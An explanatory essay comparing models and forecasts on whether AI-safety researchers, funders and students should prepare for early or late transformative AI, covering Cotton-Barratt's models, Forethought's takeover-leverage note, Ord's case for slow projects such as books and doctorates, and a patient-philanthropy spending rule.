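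Even a ratio of 3.3 would not justify moving everyone to early AI, because each unit of work added there lowers the value of the next. On the median guesses, the two kinds of work become equally valuable when the total work for late AI is about three times the total for early AI. The researchers expected it to be ten times the total for early AI.

Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people would neglect early AI without using a model. They might give it too much attention, since people like problems that are close and concrete. But people also hate looking silly, and if someone gives early AI a 1 percent chance and spends twenty years preparing for it, the work will almost certainly look like a waste afterwards, even if the 1 percent was reasonable. He thought the fear of looking silly was probably the stronger effect.

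### If returns are not logarithmic

The ratio of 3.3 depends heavily on the factor of 10 for the difference in total work, and that factor multiplies the ratio by the full 10 only if returns are logarithmic. Suppose, more generally, that the marginal value of work is proportional to 1/(total work)^k. Logarithmic returns correspond to k = 1 and square-root returns to k = 0.5. If k = 0, returns don't diminish. The ratio in the direct-value model is then 0.22 × 1.5 × 10^k, or 0.33 × 10^k.

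In the growth model, an extra unit still raises the later total by a fixed percentage, but the value of a 1 percent rise now depends on the total. If the late total is again ten times the early one, the ratio becomes 0.66 × 10^(k − 1).

| k | Returns | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | Square root | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 3.3 | 0.66 |
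| 1.5 | Steeper than logarithmic | 10.4 | 2.1 |

In the direct-value model, work for early AI is more valuable than work for late AI only if k is above about 0.48. Square-root returns, which Wagner-Döbler found in new fields, fall almost exactly at that threshold. AI safety was a very new field in 2015, so work for early AI could easily have had no advantage instead of a threefold one. In the growth model, work for early AI is more valuable only if k is above about 1.18, meaning returns must diminish faster than logarithmically.

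Changing k can't make the formula represent a problem that requires a minimum amount of work. If people can't do that much before early AI arrives, an extra unit of work is useless, but the formula gives it a high value because the total is small.

### The same models with forecasts from 2026

Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035. The median guess of 0.22 implies an 18 percent chance that AI arrives by then, given that it arrives by 2085. Many forecasters now expect AI much sooner, so the following illustration ends the early period in early 2031 and counts any later arrival as late.

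Ord gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years of his 2026 essay on broad timelines, which makes p(S)/p(L) equal to 0.25. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives about a 50 percent chance, in a comment on that essay, that AI systems will fully automate AI research and development in that time, which makes the ratio about 1.

Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the earliest dates of the three, but for an easier milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Halstead gives a 60 percent chance of reaching it by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035, assuming companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The 60 percent gives a ratio of 1.5, or slightly more with another year added. In *Q1 2026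 timelines update* (2026), his colleagues Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for the same milestone.

The other inputs are invented or carried over from 2015. The relevance ratio stays at 1.5 and returns are logarithmic. Total relevant work grows by 25 percent a year, and late AI arrives ten years after early AI, so r(L)/r(S) is 1.25^10, or about 9.3. The growth model appears twice, once with three times as much past work on late AI, as in the 2015 guesses, and once with three times as much on early AI.

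| Forecast | p(S)/p(L) | Direct-value model | Growth model, more past work on late AI | Growth model, more past work on early AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Greenblatt | 1 | 14 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Halstead | 1.5 | 21 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

If early AI is at least as likely as late AI, the direct-value model favours preparing for early AI even without diminishing returns. With Greenblatt's or Halstead's probabilities, the ratio is above 1 even when k is zero, but with Ord's, k must be above 0.44 for the ratio to exceed 1. The case is also weaker if the field grows more slowly. If total work grows by only 10 percent a year, the late total is 2.6 times the early one, and Ord's probabilities give a ratio of 0.97.

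In the growth model, whether to prepare for early or late AI depends mostly on how much work has already been done for each. In 2015 the median guess was that three times as much had been done for late AI as for early AI. Researchers now spend much of their time on language models already in use, and Ord suspects that people working on AI risk are hedging strongly against an early arrival, perhaps even betting on it. If they have already done three times as much work for early AI, preparing for late AI is the better choice in the growth model on all three forecasts. How much present research would still be useful after another ten years of technical change therefore matters as much as the forecast dates.

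### What preventing a takeover is worth

In Cotton-Barratt's models, averting a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill question this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note Forethought published in January 2026. They compare scenarios by leverage, meaning how much an extra unit of effort achieves if a scenario happens, and leave aside how likely each scenario is.

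In their three scenarios, AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In each, they expect an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress that begins once AI systems do AI research themselves.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably develops advanced AI first. Progress is then extremely fast because it comes mainly from better software. Governments have had little time to adopt AI, and no binding international agreements exist. People in AI safety are fairly rich from investments in AI companies but can't spend most of the money well in time.

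By 2035, China has a substantial chance of leading in AI, and other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading American companies. AI as good as today's will have had almost a decade to spread through the economy. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower in the 2045 scenario than in the others, so people may have time to use human-level AI systems to help make the transition safe.

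Taylor and MacAskill divide useful work into two kinds. One reduces the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The other improves the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

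For example, suppose there is an 80 percent chance of avoiding takeover, and a future without takeover is worth 0.25 on a scale from 0 (a future after takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.0025, to the expected value of the future. Raising the value of a future without takeover from 0.25 to 0.26 adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008.

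If advanced AI arrives later, the future could be better or worse. Slower progress gives institutions more warning of problems and more AI labour to solve them, and it gives science and philosophy more years to advance. But authoritarian governments, particularly China's, are likely to have more influence. People also spend more years at risk from engineered pandemics and wars between great powers before they have advanced AI to help prevent them.

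To estimate the balance, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed four probabilities. All four are conditional on no AI takeover, and each is also conditional on things having gone well in the rows above it. Multiplying the four gives the value of the future. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell and MacAskill's second.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
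| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or of bargaining between values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's 76 percent is an example of how the authors reason. In the 2027 scenario, she gives China a 10 percent chance of gaining decisive superiority over every rival, and about a 50 percent chance that extreme concentration of power would follow if it did. She gives the United States an 85 percent chance of such superiority, and a 22 percent risk of a coup if it gains it. These add 5 and 18.7 percentage points of risk, or about 24 percent in total, which leaves 76 percent.

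On Taylor's published figures, the future is worth 29 percent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, and on MacAskill's it is worth 54 percent more. Compared with the 2045 scenario, it is worth 93 percent more on Taylor's figures and 58 percent more on MacAskill's. In the paper, these ranges are rounded to 30-50 percent and 55-90 percent. However, Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. Correcting this lowers her advantage for 2035 over 2045 from 93 to 75 percent and leaves the order of the scenarios the same.

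Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates of the value of the future differ by a factor of almost five in the 2027 scenario, mainly because MacAskill thinks good enough values are much rarer. Most of this difference cancels out when each compares the three dates. They name extreme concentration of power as the main reason an early arrival makes the future worse, but the row for it improves by only 5 to 8 percent between 2027 and 2035. The rows for values and reflection improve more, by 10 to 22 percent. Less extreme concentration of power partly explains the change in values, but the values and reflection rows are also highly speculative. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about reflection.

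Forethought presents the calculation as rough. Taylor and MacAskill began by expecting later arrivals to be better and ended up unsure. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first. They care more about the general point that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what happens afterwards.

### Why researchers and funders get different advice

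If the future is worth 30-50 percent more in the 2035 scenario, someone trying to prevent takeover should focus on the 2027 scenario only if she can reduce the risk by at least 30-50 percent more in that scenario. For example, if she could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she would need to lower it by more than about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. The risk of takeover is probably higher if AI comes early, because fast progress leaves less time to react and makes it harder to use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Fewer other people will have worked on the risk by then, and there will be no time to train newcomers, so skilled people will be the scarce resource.

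Funders, by contrast, would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years, because it takes time for new organisations to grow and new researchers to learn. With a 2035 deadline, they can increase their spending gradually and may later be able to pay for AI labour on a large scale. Forethought therefore advises them to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035.

Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model can show what the advice to funders depends on. If all relevant work grows by 25 percent a year, it will be 5.96 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. A year of research done now would then reduce the risk about a sixth as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 scenario. Allowing for the better future in the 2035 scenario, the research would be worth about a quarter as much there, so the researcher still has a strong reason to prepare for 2027.

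A funder can invest while she waits, and at 10 percent a year her money becomes 2.14 times as large over the same eight years. Spending it for the 2035 scenario reduces risk 0.36 times as much (2.14/5.96) as spending it all effectively in the 2027 scenario. Adjusting for the better future raises this figure to between 0.46 and 0.55. She should therefore focus on the 2035 scenario only if she could spend less than about half of her money effectively before the end of 2027. If she could spend only a quarter of it effectively by then, the 2035 scenario would give her about twice the leverage.

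Growth in the community trying to reduce the risk also matters. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the EA Forum copy of the note, gives the evidence for the note's estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10-25 percent a year. The number of people grew by 10-20 percent a year between 2015 and 2020, according to an estimate by Benjamin Todd, and committed money grew by 24 percent a year, excluding funds from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. If a community's resources grow as fast as everyone else's, it can wait without its share of the total shrinking.

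Forethought tentatively favours the 2045 scenario for work that improves the future, because takeover is less likely there and an improvement has a better chance of mattering. Forethought doesn't know whether people could achieve larger improvements if AI arrived late. They would understand the problems better, but people in AI safety now work at or with the leading AI companies and would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

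Some projects also suit only early AI or only late AI. Outreach to students, support for politicians early in their careers and building a safety field in China all take many years. Detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon. Forethought warns that people can't always postpone preparing for late AI without loss, because slow projects have to start well before they produce results.

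### The case for concentrating on early AI

Greenblatt agrees with much of Ord's essay but thinks most people, or at least most of the available talent, should concentrate on AI that comes early. He gives about a 25 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50 percent chance that it will within five. He also thinks early scenarios offer more leverage.

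Two of Greenblatt's reasons correspond to terms in Cotton-Barratt's model. Preparing for early AI is more neglected, which makes r(S) small. It is also easier to target, which raises n(S), because less will have changed by the time early AI arrives. Researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones and talk to the companies likely to build them. Greenblatt adds that people may think more concretely and with less bias about events that are close.

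His remaining reason for expecting higher leverage in early scenarios is that they are riskier, and he thinks most ways of helping achieve more where the risk is higher. This holds only up to a point. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney explains that people who think the overall risk is low should expect much of it to come from AI arriving unusually early, and prepare for that. People who think disaster is very likely may do better to prepare for late AI, because humanity may survive mostly in worlds where it had more time.

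If the chance of success s follows a logistic curve, a small push raises it by an amount proportional to s × (1 − s), so the push helps most when success and failure are equally likely. If the chance of success is 50 percent with early AI and 90 percent with late AI, the same push raises it 2.8 times as much with early AI as with late AI. If the chances are 5 percent and 50 percent, the push raises it 5.3 times as much with late AI. Greenblatt says his argument is sensitive to his views on risk.

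He also expects work aimed at early AI to remain useful if AI comes late, and work aimed at late AI to transfer less well if AI comes early. Delaney makes the related argument that someone who prepares for early AI and turns out to be wrong still has time to change plans, though not always enough for slow projects such as building a community.

Uneven transfer could change the result of Cotton-Barratt's growth model. Suppose, for illustration, that work for early AI is half as valuable as work for late AI if AI comes late, and that work for late AI is a fifth as valuable as work for early AI if AI comes early. With the model's ratio of 0.66, a unit of work for early AI is then worth 0.66 + 0.5, or 1.16, and a unit for late AI is worth 1 + 0.2 × 0.66, or 1.13, so preparing for late AI no longer has the advantage.

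Greenblatt thinks such work does little harm if AI comes late. Someone replying to his comment objected that AI companies use the same reasoning to justify racing ahead, saying that AI is coming soon and that careful people should build it first. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worried that if a large effort gave the impression that AI was certain to come soon, and it didn't, people might stop listening to warnings about AI that comes later. He thought the field could guard against this.

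*Timelines to what?*, a post on the Substack of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, quantifies Greenblatt's argument. It starts from the idea that people will make the important decisions about AI over many years, before and after any single milestone. Greenblatt endorsed a rough estimate of how much of the importance falls in each period. The post multiplies each period's share by an estimate of leverage, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

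| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029-2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033-2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Greenblatt thinks AI is as likely as not to have automated its own research by March 2031, but even for him, 60 percent of the important decisions come after 2032. Adjusting for leverage moves most of the weight to the period before 2033. However, the leverage figures are weakly supported. They are adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the post concedes that they may be "totally wrong".

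The post applies the weights to someone considering a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028, which would make her 40 percent more effective from 2029 to 2036. Without the adjustment, she gives up 15 points of importance while studying and gains 40 percent of 45, or 18 points, so the degree is worth it. With the adjustment, she gives up 44 points and gains about 17, so it isn't. The degree stops being worth it once leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times what it is from 2029 to 2036, which is far below the factor of 3.

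### Which premises the two sides dispute

For an experienced researcher trying to prevent takeover, Greenblatt and Forethought give nearly the same advice, which is to prepare for early AI. Forethought's adjustment for the value of the future is too small to reverse a threefold difference in leverage, since dividing 3 by 1.29 or 1.54 still leaves early AI ahead by a factor of about 2.

They differ more over how many people that advice covers. Greenblatt applies it to most of the available talent, while Forethought limits it to people with the experience to contribute immediately and directs funders elsewhere. A student who needs three years of training can't do much about AI that arrives in 2027, even if that scenario is neglected. By December 2026, Forethought's earliest scenario has only about a year left, so fewer people can still prepare for it than when the note came out. Greenblatt's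 five-year window leaves more time for training, and someone could accept his argument for AI in 2030 but think it is too late to start most projects for 2027.

They also disagree about work to improve the future. The counterargument Greenblatt finds most persuasive is that a large share of effort should go to such work, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late. He rejects both premises for now but is very uncertain about them.

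MacAskill's estimates show why the share matters. In his 2027 scenario, the future without a takeover is worth 4.4 percent of the best achievable one. If the risk of takeover were 20 percent, eliminating it would add 0.2 × 0.044, or 0.0088. Raising the value of the future without a takeover from 4.4 to 5.5 percent would add as much, even with the risk still at 20 percent. Someone who shares his estimates and thinks such improvements are feasible has a strong reason to work on them, which according to Forethought means preparing mainly for AI that comes late.

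## Starting a project that takes five years to pay off

Some projects take too long to help if AI comes early. Someone who wants to write a book about AI policy, for example, could instead spend the next year briefing officials. If she expects the book to do more good, she has to decide how much more would make up for the risk that AI arrives before anyone reads it.

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that people working on advanced AI probably undervalue projects that need five or more years. His examples include founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, completing a doctorate, changing careers and rising through a government department. Most of these do less good than quicker options if one counts only the results of the next three years.

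### Why the forecasts are so wide

Experts have disagreed about AI timelines for years, and new evidence hasn't settled the matter. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be equivalent to a new country of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to be nearly sure that many well-informed people are wrong. Ord thinks that much confidence is unreasonable, because when two equally good experts disagree, each has the better view only about half the time.

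Individual forecasters are also very uncertain. Even Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting AI soon, gave a wide range of dates in the forecast Ord reported in March 2026 for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

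By the time Wiblin interviewed Ord that summer for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Kokotajlo had moved the late end of his range earlier. He now gave a 10 percent chance within nine months, a median of about four years and a 90 percent chance by 2040. The late end is still almost twenty times as far away as the early end.

Ord's distribution is even wider, running from three years to a hundred, with a median of 2038. His threshold is AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science. He chose it because he thinks most plans need to pay off before then. This threshold probably comes later than Kokotajlo's, since AI systems could match the best experts before companies had enough computing power to run many copies. Part of the eight-year gap between the two medians therefore comes from the different definitions.

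Wiblin doubted that the late dates deserve much weight, because forecasters who have modelled early scenarios in detail may have added a long tail without thinking hard about it. The tail could represent technical obstacles or a war between the United States and China. Ord answered that people should forecast when AI will exist, including any delay from a moratorium, rather than when companies could have built it. That is the right forecast for someone considering a slow project, since she gets the extra years whatever causes the delay. But Ord's answer doesn't show that anyone has estimated the tail carefully.

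### How much better the slow project has to be

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact. The author has to plan it, find a publisher and write it, then wait about a year for the publisher to print it and at least another year for it to influence enough people. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain not to arrive in that time.

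To compare it with a quicker project, first estimate how much good each would do if it finished in time, then multiply each estimate by the chance that it does. The slow project is better if

value of slow / value of quick > chance quick is in time / chance slow is in time.

If the quick project is certain to be in time, the slow one must be 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as valuable on Ord's odds. For someone who thinks AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within five years, the required ratio is 2. A small chance that the quick project will also be late lowers the required ratio slightly. A 5 percent chance, for example, lowers it from 1.25 to 1.19 on Ord's odds.

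The table applies the rule to other forecasts, again assuming the quick project is certain to be in time. Kokotajlo's figures come from his March distribution, which Ord split by US presidential term. Greenblatt's forecast is for AI that fully automates AI research and development.

| Forecaster | Slow project pays off | Chance AI comes first | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | In 3 years | 10% | 1.11 |
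| Ord | In 5 years | 20% | 1.25 |
| Ord | In 12 years | 50% | 2 |
| Greenblatt | In 5 years | 50% | 2 |
| Kokotajlo | By January 2029 | 28% | 1.39 |
| Kokotajlo | By January 2033 | 63% | 2.7 |
| Kokotajlo | By January 2037 | 76% | 4.2 |

Even on Kokotajlo's forecast, a project that takes almost seven years is worth choosing if it would do three times as much good as the alternative. Ord said in the interview that it is "just not that uncommon" for a longer project to have ten times the impact of short-run options. A tenfold advantage would still be eightfold after a 20 percent discount and fivefold after a 50 percent one.

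The tenfold figure has to be an average that includes the projects that fail. If a new organisation has only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, and would do ten times as much good as a year of policy work if it succeeds, it is worth no more than the policy work. Allowing for the chance of early AI, on Ord's odds, reduces its value to 0.8 times that of the policy work.

Ord's examples are all successes, and the largest took far longer than five years. He and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income, in 2009. Five years after Ord first had the idea, only dozens of people were working on it and related projects, but 17 years after the launch it had more than 10,000 members. AI governance took about ten years to grow from an idea that Ord had to ask a colleague to explain into a field with hundreds of practitioners. If the chance of AI rises steadily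 from Ord's 20 percent at five years to his 50 percent at twelve, a ten-year project has a 41 percent chance of being too late and needs a ratio of 1.7. A 17-year project needs a ratio above 2.

When someone's best option before considering AI timelines would take five to ten years, Ord guesses that it would still be the best about half the time after she allowed for them. He has no data for this, and the true fraction depends on how much better people's best options usually are than their second best.

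Ord also thinks fear of regret makes people too cautious. If an author finished her manuscript after three and a half years and transformative AI arrived before it was published, she would feel terrible about her choice. But she chose correctly if the book had an 80 percent chance of being in time and would have done twice as much good as anything else she could have done. Ord says people should stop asking whether there is some chance they will feel like "a chump".

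### Neglect, a changed world and unfinished work

The rule assumes that a quick project does the same amount of good whenever AI arrives. Ord points out that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work now more valuable. He says this sometimes matters more than the risk that a slow project finishes too late.

If returns diminish with the total amount of work, as in Cotton-Barratt's models, this advantage comes from the chance that AI arrives early, when less work has been done. Suppose a quick project achieves three times as much if AI arrives within five years as it does if AI arrives later. On Ord's odds, its expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4. A slow project counts only if AI arrives later, so to match the quick project it must achieve 1.4/0.8, or 1.75, times as much in that case. Without the effect of neglect, the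 required ratio would be 1/0.8, or 1.25. At even odds, the ratio is 2 without neglect and 4 with it. On these assumptions, neglect raises the required ratio by more than the risk of being late does.

A slow project is also easier to justify if it produces value before it is finished. Half a book may be worth little, but its writer can publish her main arguments as essays while she works on it. A doctoral student publishes papers before she graduates, and an official can influence some decisions long before she runs a department. If a slow project keeps 30 percent of its value when AI interrupts it, that 30 percent is also worth three times as much because it arrives while the field is neglected.

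Even a project that finishes in time may no longer be needed. Ord notes that by 2035 the core technology may have changed, China may have invaded Taiwan, and unemployment may have turned the public against AI. Export controls may also have helped China by pushing it to build its own chip industry. He therefore advises people with long plans to rely less on the details of today's politics and technology. For example, a guide to influencing today's leading companies would become outdated much sooner than a textbook on verifying treaties.

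The next table adds these effects one at a time. The threefold leverage and both 30 percent figures are invented.

| Assumptions | Ratio needed, 20% chance AI comes first | Ratio needed, 50% chance AI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| The simple rule | 1.25 | 2 |
| Quick work achieves three times as much if AI comes early | 1.75 | 4 |
| The slow project also keeps 30% of its value if AI interrupts it | 1.43 | 2.1 |
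| Changes in the world also cost the slow project 30% of its value if AI comes late | 1.89 | 2.5 |

If the quick project's results also lose 30 percent of their value by then, the figures in the last row drop to 1.57 and 2.3. Such a loss seems likely for work on today's AI models, because companies keep replacing them.

Keeping some of an interrupted project's value matters most to people who expect AI soon. Keeping 30 percent lowers the ratio from 4 to 2.1 at even odds, but only from 1.75 to 1.43 on Ord's odds. Someone with Greenblatt's forecast who wants to start a slow project should therefore look for one that produces useful results each year.

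A changed world can also make a slow project more valuable. Ord's example is AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's search for a fundamentally different way of making AI safe, with stronger guarantees. The work may seem irrelevant if companies automate AI research next year. But if in ten years governments become open to delaying superintelligence, a credible safe alternative could make them more likely to agree, because they wouldn't have to give up the technology's benefits permanently.

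### Doctorates and shorter training

A doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country, according to *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, an EA Forum post by someone who left an AI safety PhD in Germany. If the degree is useful only once finished, then under Ord's forecast a three-year doctorate must be 1.11 times as valuable as a quick alternative to break even, and a seven-year one about 1.4 times. Under Kokotajlo's March forecast, the ratios are about 1.4 and 2.7. These figures are too low for someone who wants the degree mainly as a credential, because a graduate also needs time to find a job and do something useful in it.

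People disagree about how much the research done during a doctorate is worth. The post's author thinks most academic papers have no effect on the world, partly because academics are far from the companies that could use their results and often choose problems that don't matter in practice. Students may wait months or years to learn whether a project worked, and many meet only once a week with a supervisor who may not know the subject well. On this view, a doctorate interrupted by AI would lose most of its value.

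The same post gives reasons to do a doctorate anyway. Students can try out their own ideas and learn to judge which are good, and a doctoral place is often easier to get than a job at a safety organisation. The place may also have otherwise gone to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation would have hired another safety researcher. A doctorate adds credibility in AI governance, and aspiring professors need one. It matters much less in machine learning, where the heads of interpretability research at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree.

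One commenter objected that a doctorate is the easiest way for someone without one to get paid to do research, and that students can attend fellowships and training programmes during it. For such a student the doctorate is largely a research job, so comparing it with five years of waiting overstates what the student gives up.

The main advice in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, an earlier EA Forum post, is that personal fit may matter more than the forecast. The post also warns against paying too much attention to median dates. The simple rule gives some support to the point about fit. Moving from Ord's odds to even odds raises the bar for a five-year project from 1.25 to 2, a factor of 1.6. If a student would be twice as productive in a doctorate as in the job she could get instead, her fit outweighs that change in forecast.

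Students can also limit the loss by leaving. Before starting, the German student decided to review the choice later and to leave if it was going badly. The student did leave, unhappy, unproductive and no longer convinced that the work mattered. A student who plans a review after one year initially risks one year instead of five, and by the review she will know more about AI and her own ability. For the same reason, the post recommends trying an internship, a fellowship or a job before applying.

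Some people can switch to useful work much faster. Benjamin Todd said in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded, that people without a background in AI can move into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him, refers readers to "How to get into AI safety in 3 months", a guide by Matt Beard, a careers adviser at the same organisation. These are advisers' judgements about what is possible. Neither source gives figures for how many people who try succeed, or how long newcomers take to become useful once they have a job.

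A master's degree falls between these options. Despite the poor result for a student starting in 2027, *Timelines to what?* calls the degree a fairly flexible investment because it is still quite useful if AI doesn't arrive before 2029.

### Students and established professionals

Todd thinks someone who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. A student's ability to help therefore grows with time, while AI work becomes less neglected and offers less leverage. He says the best year to aim for is when these two curves cross.

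This picture is helpful as a rough guide, but the point where the curves cross depends on the units chosen for each. The best time to act is when the product of ability and leverage is highest, counting the falling chance that AI hasn't arrived yet as part of leverage. This happens when a year's gain in ability just offsets that year's fall in leverage. A tenfold gain in ten years is 26 percent a year, so further preparation at that rate is worthwhile as long as leverage falls by less than about 21 percent a year. An experienced official whose ability grows by only 5 percent a year should aim for a much earlier date, which agrees with Todd's advice that established people can concentrate on early scenarios.

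Ord considers a similar case, in which someone has a 50 percent chance of reaching a senior AI policy post by 2035. If the chance that AI has arrived rises steadily from 20 percent in 2031 to 50 percent in 2038, there is a 63 percent chance that it won't have arrived by 2035. Her chance of reaching the post in time is therefore about 31 percent. If she achieves nothing on the way up, the post must be worth at least 3.2 times as much as her quick alternative. The post easily meets that threshold if Todd's factor of 10 is right. On Greenblatt's forecast the threshold would be higher, and the argument for pursuing the post would depend much more on what she could do as a junior official.

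There is little evidence on how long such careers take to pay off. Todd recalls that in about 2015 or 2016, 80,000 Hours encouraged people to work on AI, and says those who did are now often senior in important nonprofits and safety teams. This suggests a decade is long enough for some people to become influential, but he doesn't say how many tried, or how many were influential after five years.

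### Who should take the slow projects

In the interview, Wiblin put Greenblatt's case for early scenarios to Ord. Ord agreed with nearly all of it and conceded that he had perhaps focused too much on the risk of finishing too late and too little on the other advantages of work that pays off soon. But he said these advantages don't apply equally to everyone. A safety theorist with a distant deadline might drift into unproductive work, while someone rising through government has short-term goals at each stage.

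Ord therefore wants people to specialise, so that the community covers the range of possible AGI dates without each person having to. In his view, people who can do valuable work now should continue, while those with a rare chance to build something much larger over eight years should take it. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises the error as treating one date as certain and letting everyone else make the same bet.

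Ord was particularly frustrated by people declaring that everybody should do only work that pays off within a year. This advice could stop someone in another profession from spending a year learning AI policy, even if she would then be useful for a decade. Wiblin hadn't heard anyone put it so strongly, and suggested that people who say this are exasperated by how little urgency governments show. Ord shares that frustration, and thinks governments are making a much bigger mistake by neglecting the possibility that AI arrives early than his colleagues are by neglecting slow projects.

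One reader of the March essay disagreed with Ord's claim that the AI safety community already hedges strongly against early AI. The reader thought the community did too much alignment research and too little to delay advanced AI, since researchers are less likely to solve alignment in time if AI comes soon. The reader also complained that people study the other problems AI may cause without asking how anyone would solve them if AI came soon.

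This objection affects the choice between slow and quick projects, because delaying AI makes every slow project more likely to finish in time. If a policy reduced the chance of AI arriving within five years from 50 to 20 percent, a book or doctorate that takes five years would become 1.6 times as valuable in expectation. Ord also favours a moratorium on superintelligence, but he expects an international treaty to take years of groundwork. Negotiating a treaty is therefore a slow project too, and AI could arrive before it is finished.

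## A patient donor with a long-lasting endowment

Few slow projects take more than a couple of decades to produce results, but an endowment can stay invested for centuries. At 5 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $17 million in 200 years. The economist Philip Trammell, who studied the question at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that donors who value all generations equally should usually save far more than they do, an approach supporters call patient philanthropy.

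In an interview for 80,000 Hours, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020), he gave his main reason, which is that impatient people set the interest rate. Suppose rising incomes make it 4 percent more expensive each year to improve someone's life by a given amount. If people also care 2 percent less about their own wellbeing for each year it lies in the future, they will lend only if they earn about 6 percent interest. A donor without that impatience earns 6 percent while her costs rise by 4 percent, so she can do about 2 percent more good for each year she waits, and almost seven times as much after a century.

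Money that nobody ever spends does no good, so the donor still has to decide how much to release each year.

### The share to spend each year

Suppose one donor funds a cause alone, and spending x in a year does x^(1−η)/(1−η) units of good. An extra dollar that year is worth 1/x^η, so returns diminish faster when η is higher. At η = 1 returns are logarithmic, and the good done is ln(x) instead. Returns diminish within each year separately, so the model suits a cause that needs some work in every period better than it suits a single research question.

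The fund earns interest at rate r, and δ is the discount rate. For a donor who values all generations equally, δ includes only the chance that the fund fails or that later spending becomes useless.

A dollar saved today becomes e^(rt) dollars after t years. Each of those dollars does 1/x(t)^η units of good, which count for e^(−δt) as much as they would today. On the best plan the donor can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to another, so the product

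e^((r−δ)t) / x(t)^η

must be the same in every year. Spending therefore grows at a rate of (r − δ)/η. If the donor spends a constant share s of the fund each year, the fund grows at r − s and her spending grows with it. Setting r − s equal to (r − δ)/η gives

s = (δ − (1−η)r)/η.

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an EA Forum post, credits Ramsey (1928) with the original result and Trammell with this version. The table applies Trammell's version to a hypothetical $100 million fund, with r = 5 percent and δ = 2 percent.

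| η | Share spent each year | Spending in the first year | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7% | $0.7 million | $6.1 million | $51.9 million |
| 1 | 2% | $2 million | $9.0 million | $40.2 million |
| 2 | 3.5% | $3.5 million | $7.4 million | $15.7 million |

The rule works only if the share is positive. With these rates, the share falls to zero at η = 0.6 and to minus 1 percent with square-root returns (η = 0.5). When the share is zero or negative, the donor could improve any plan by postponing some of the spending, so no best plan exists. In practice something would eventually change, such as the interest rate or the speed at which returns diminish.

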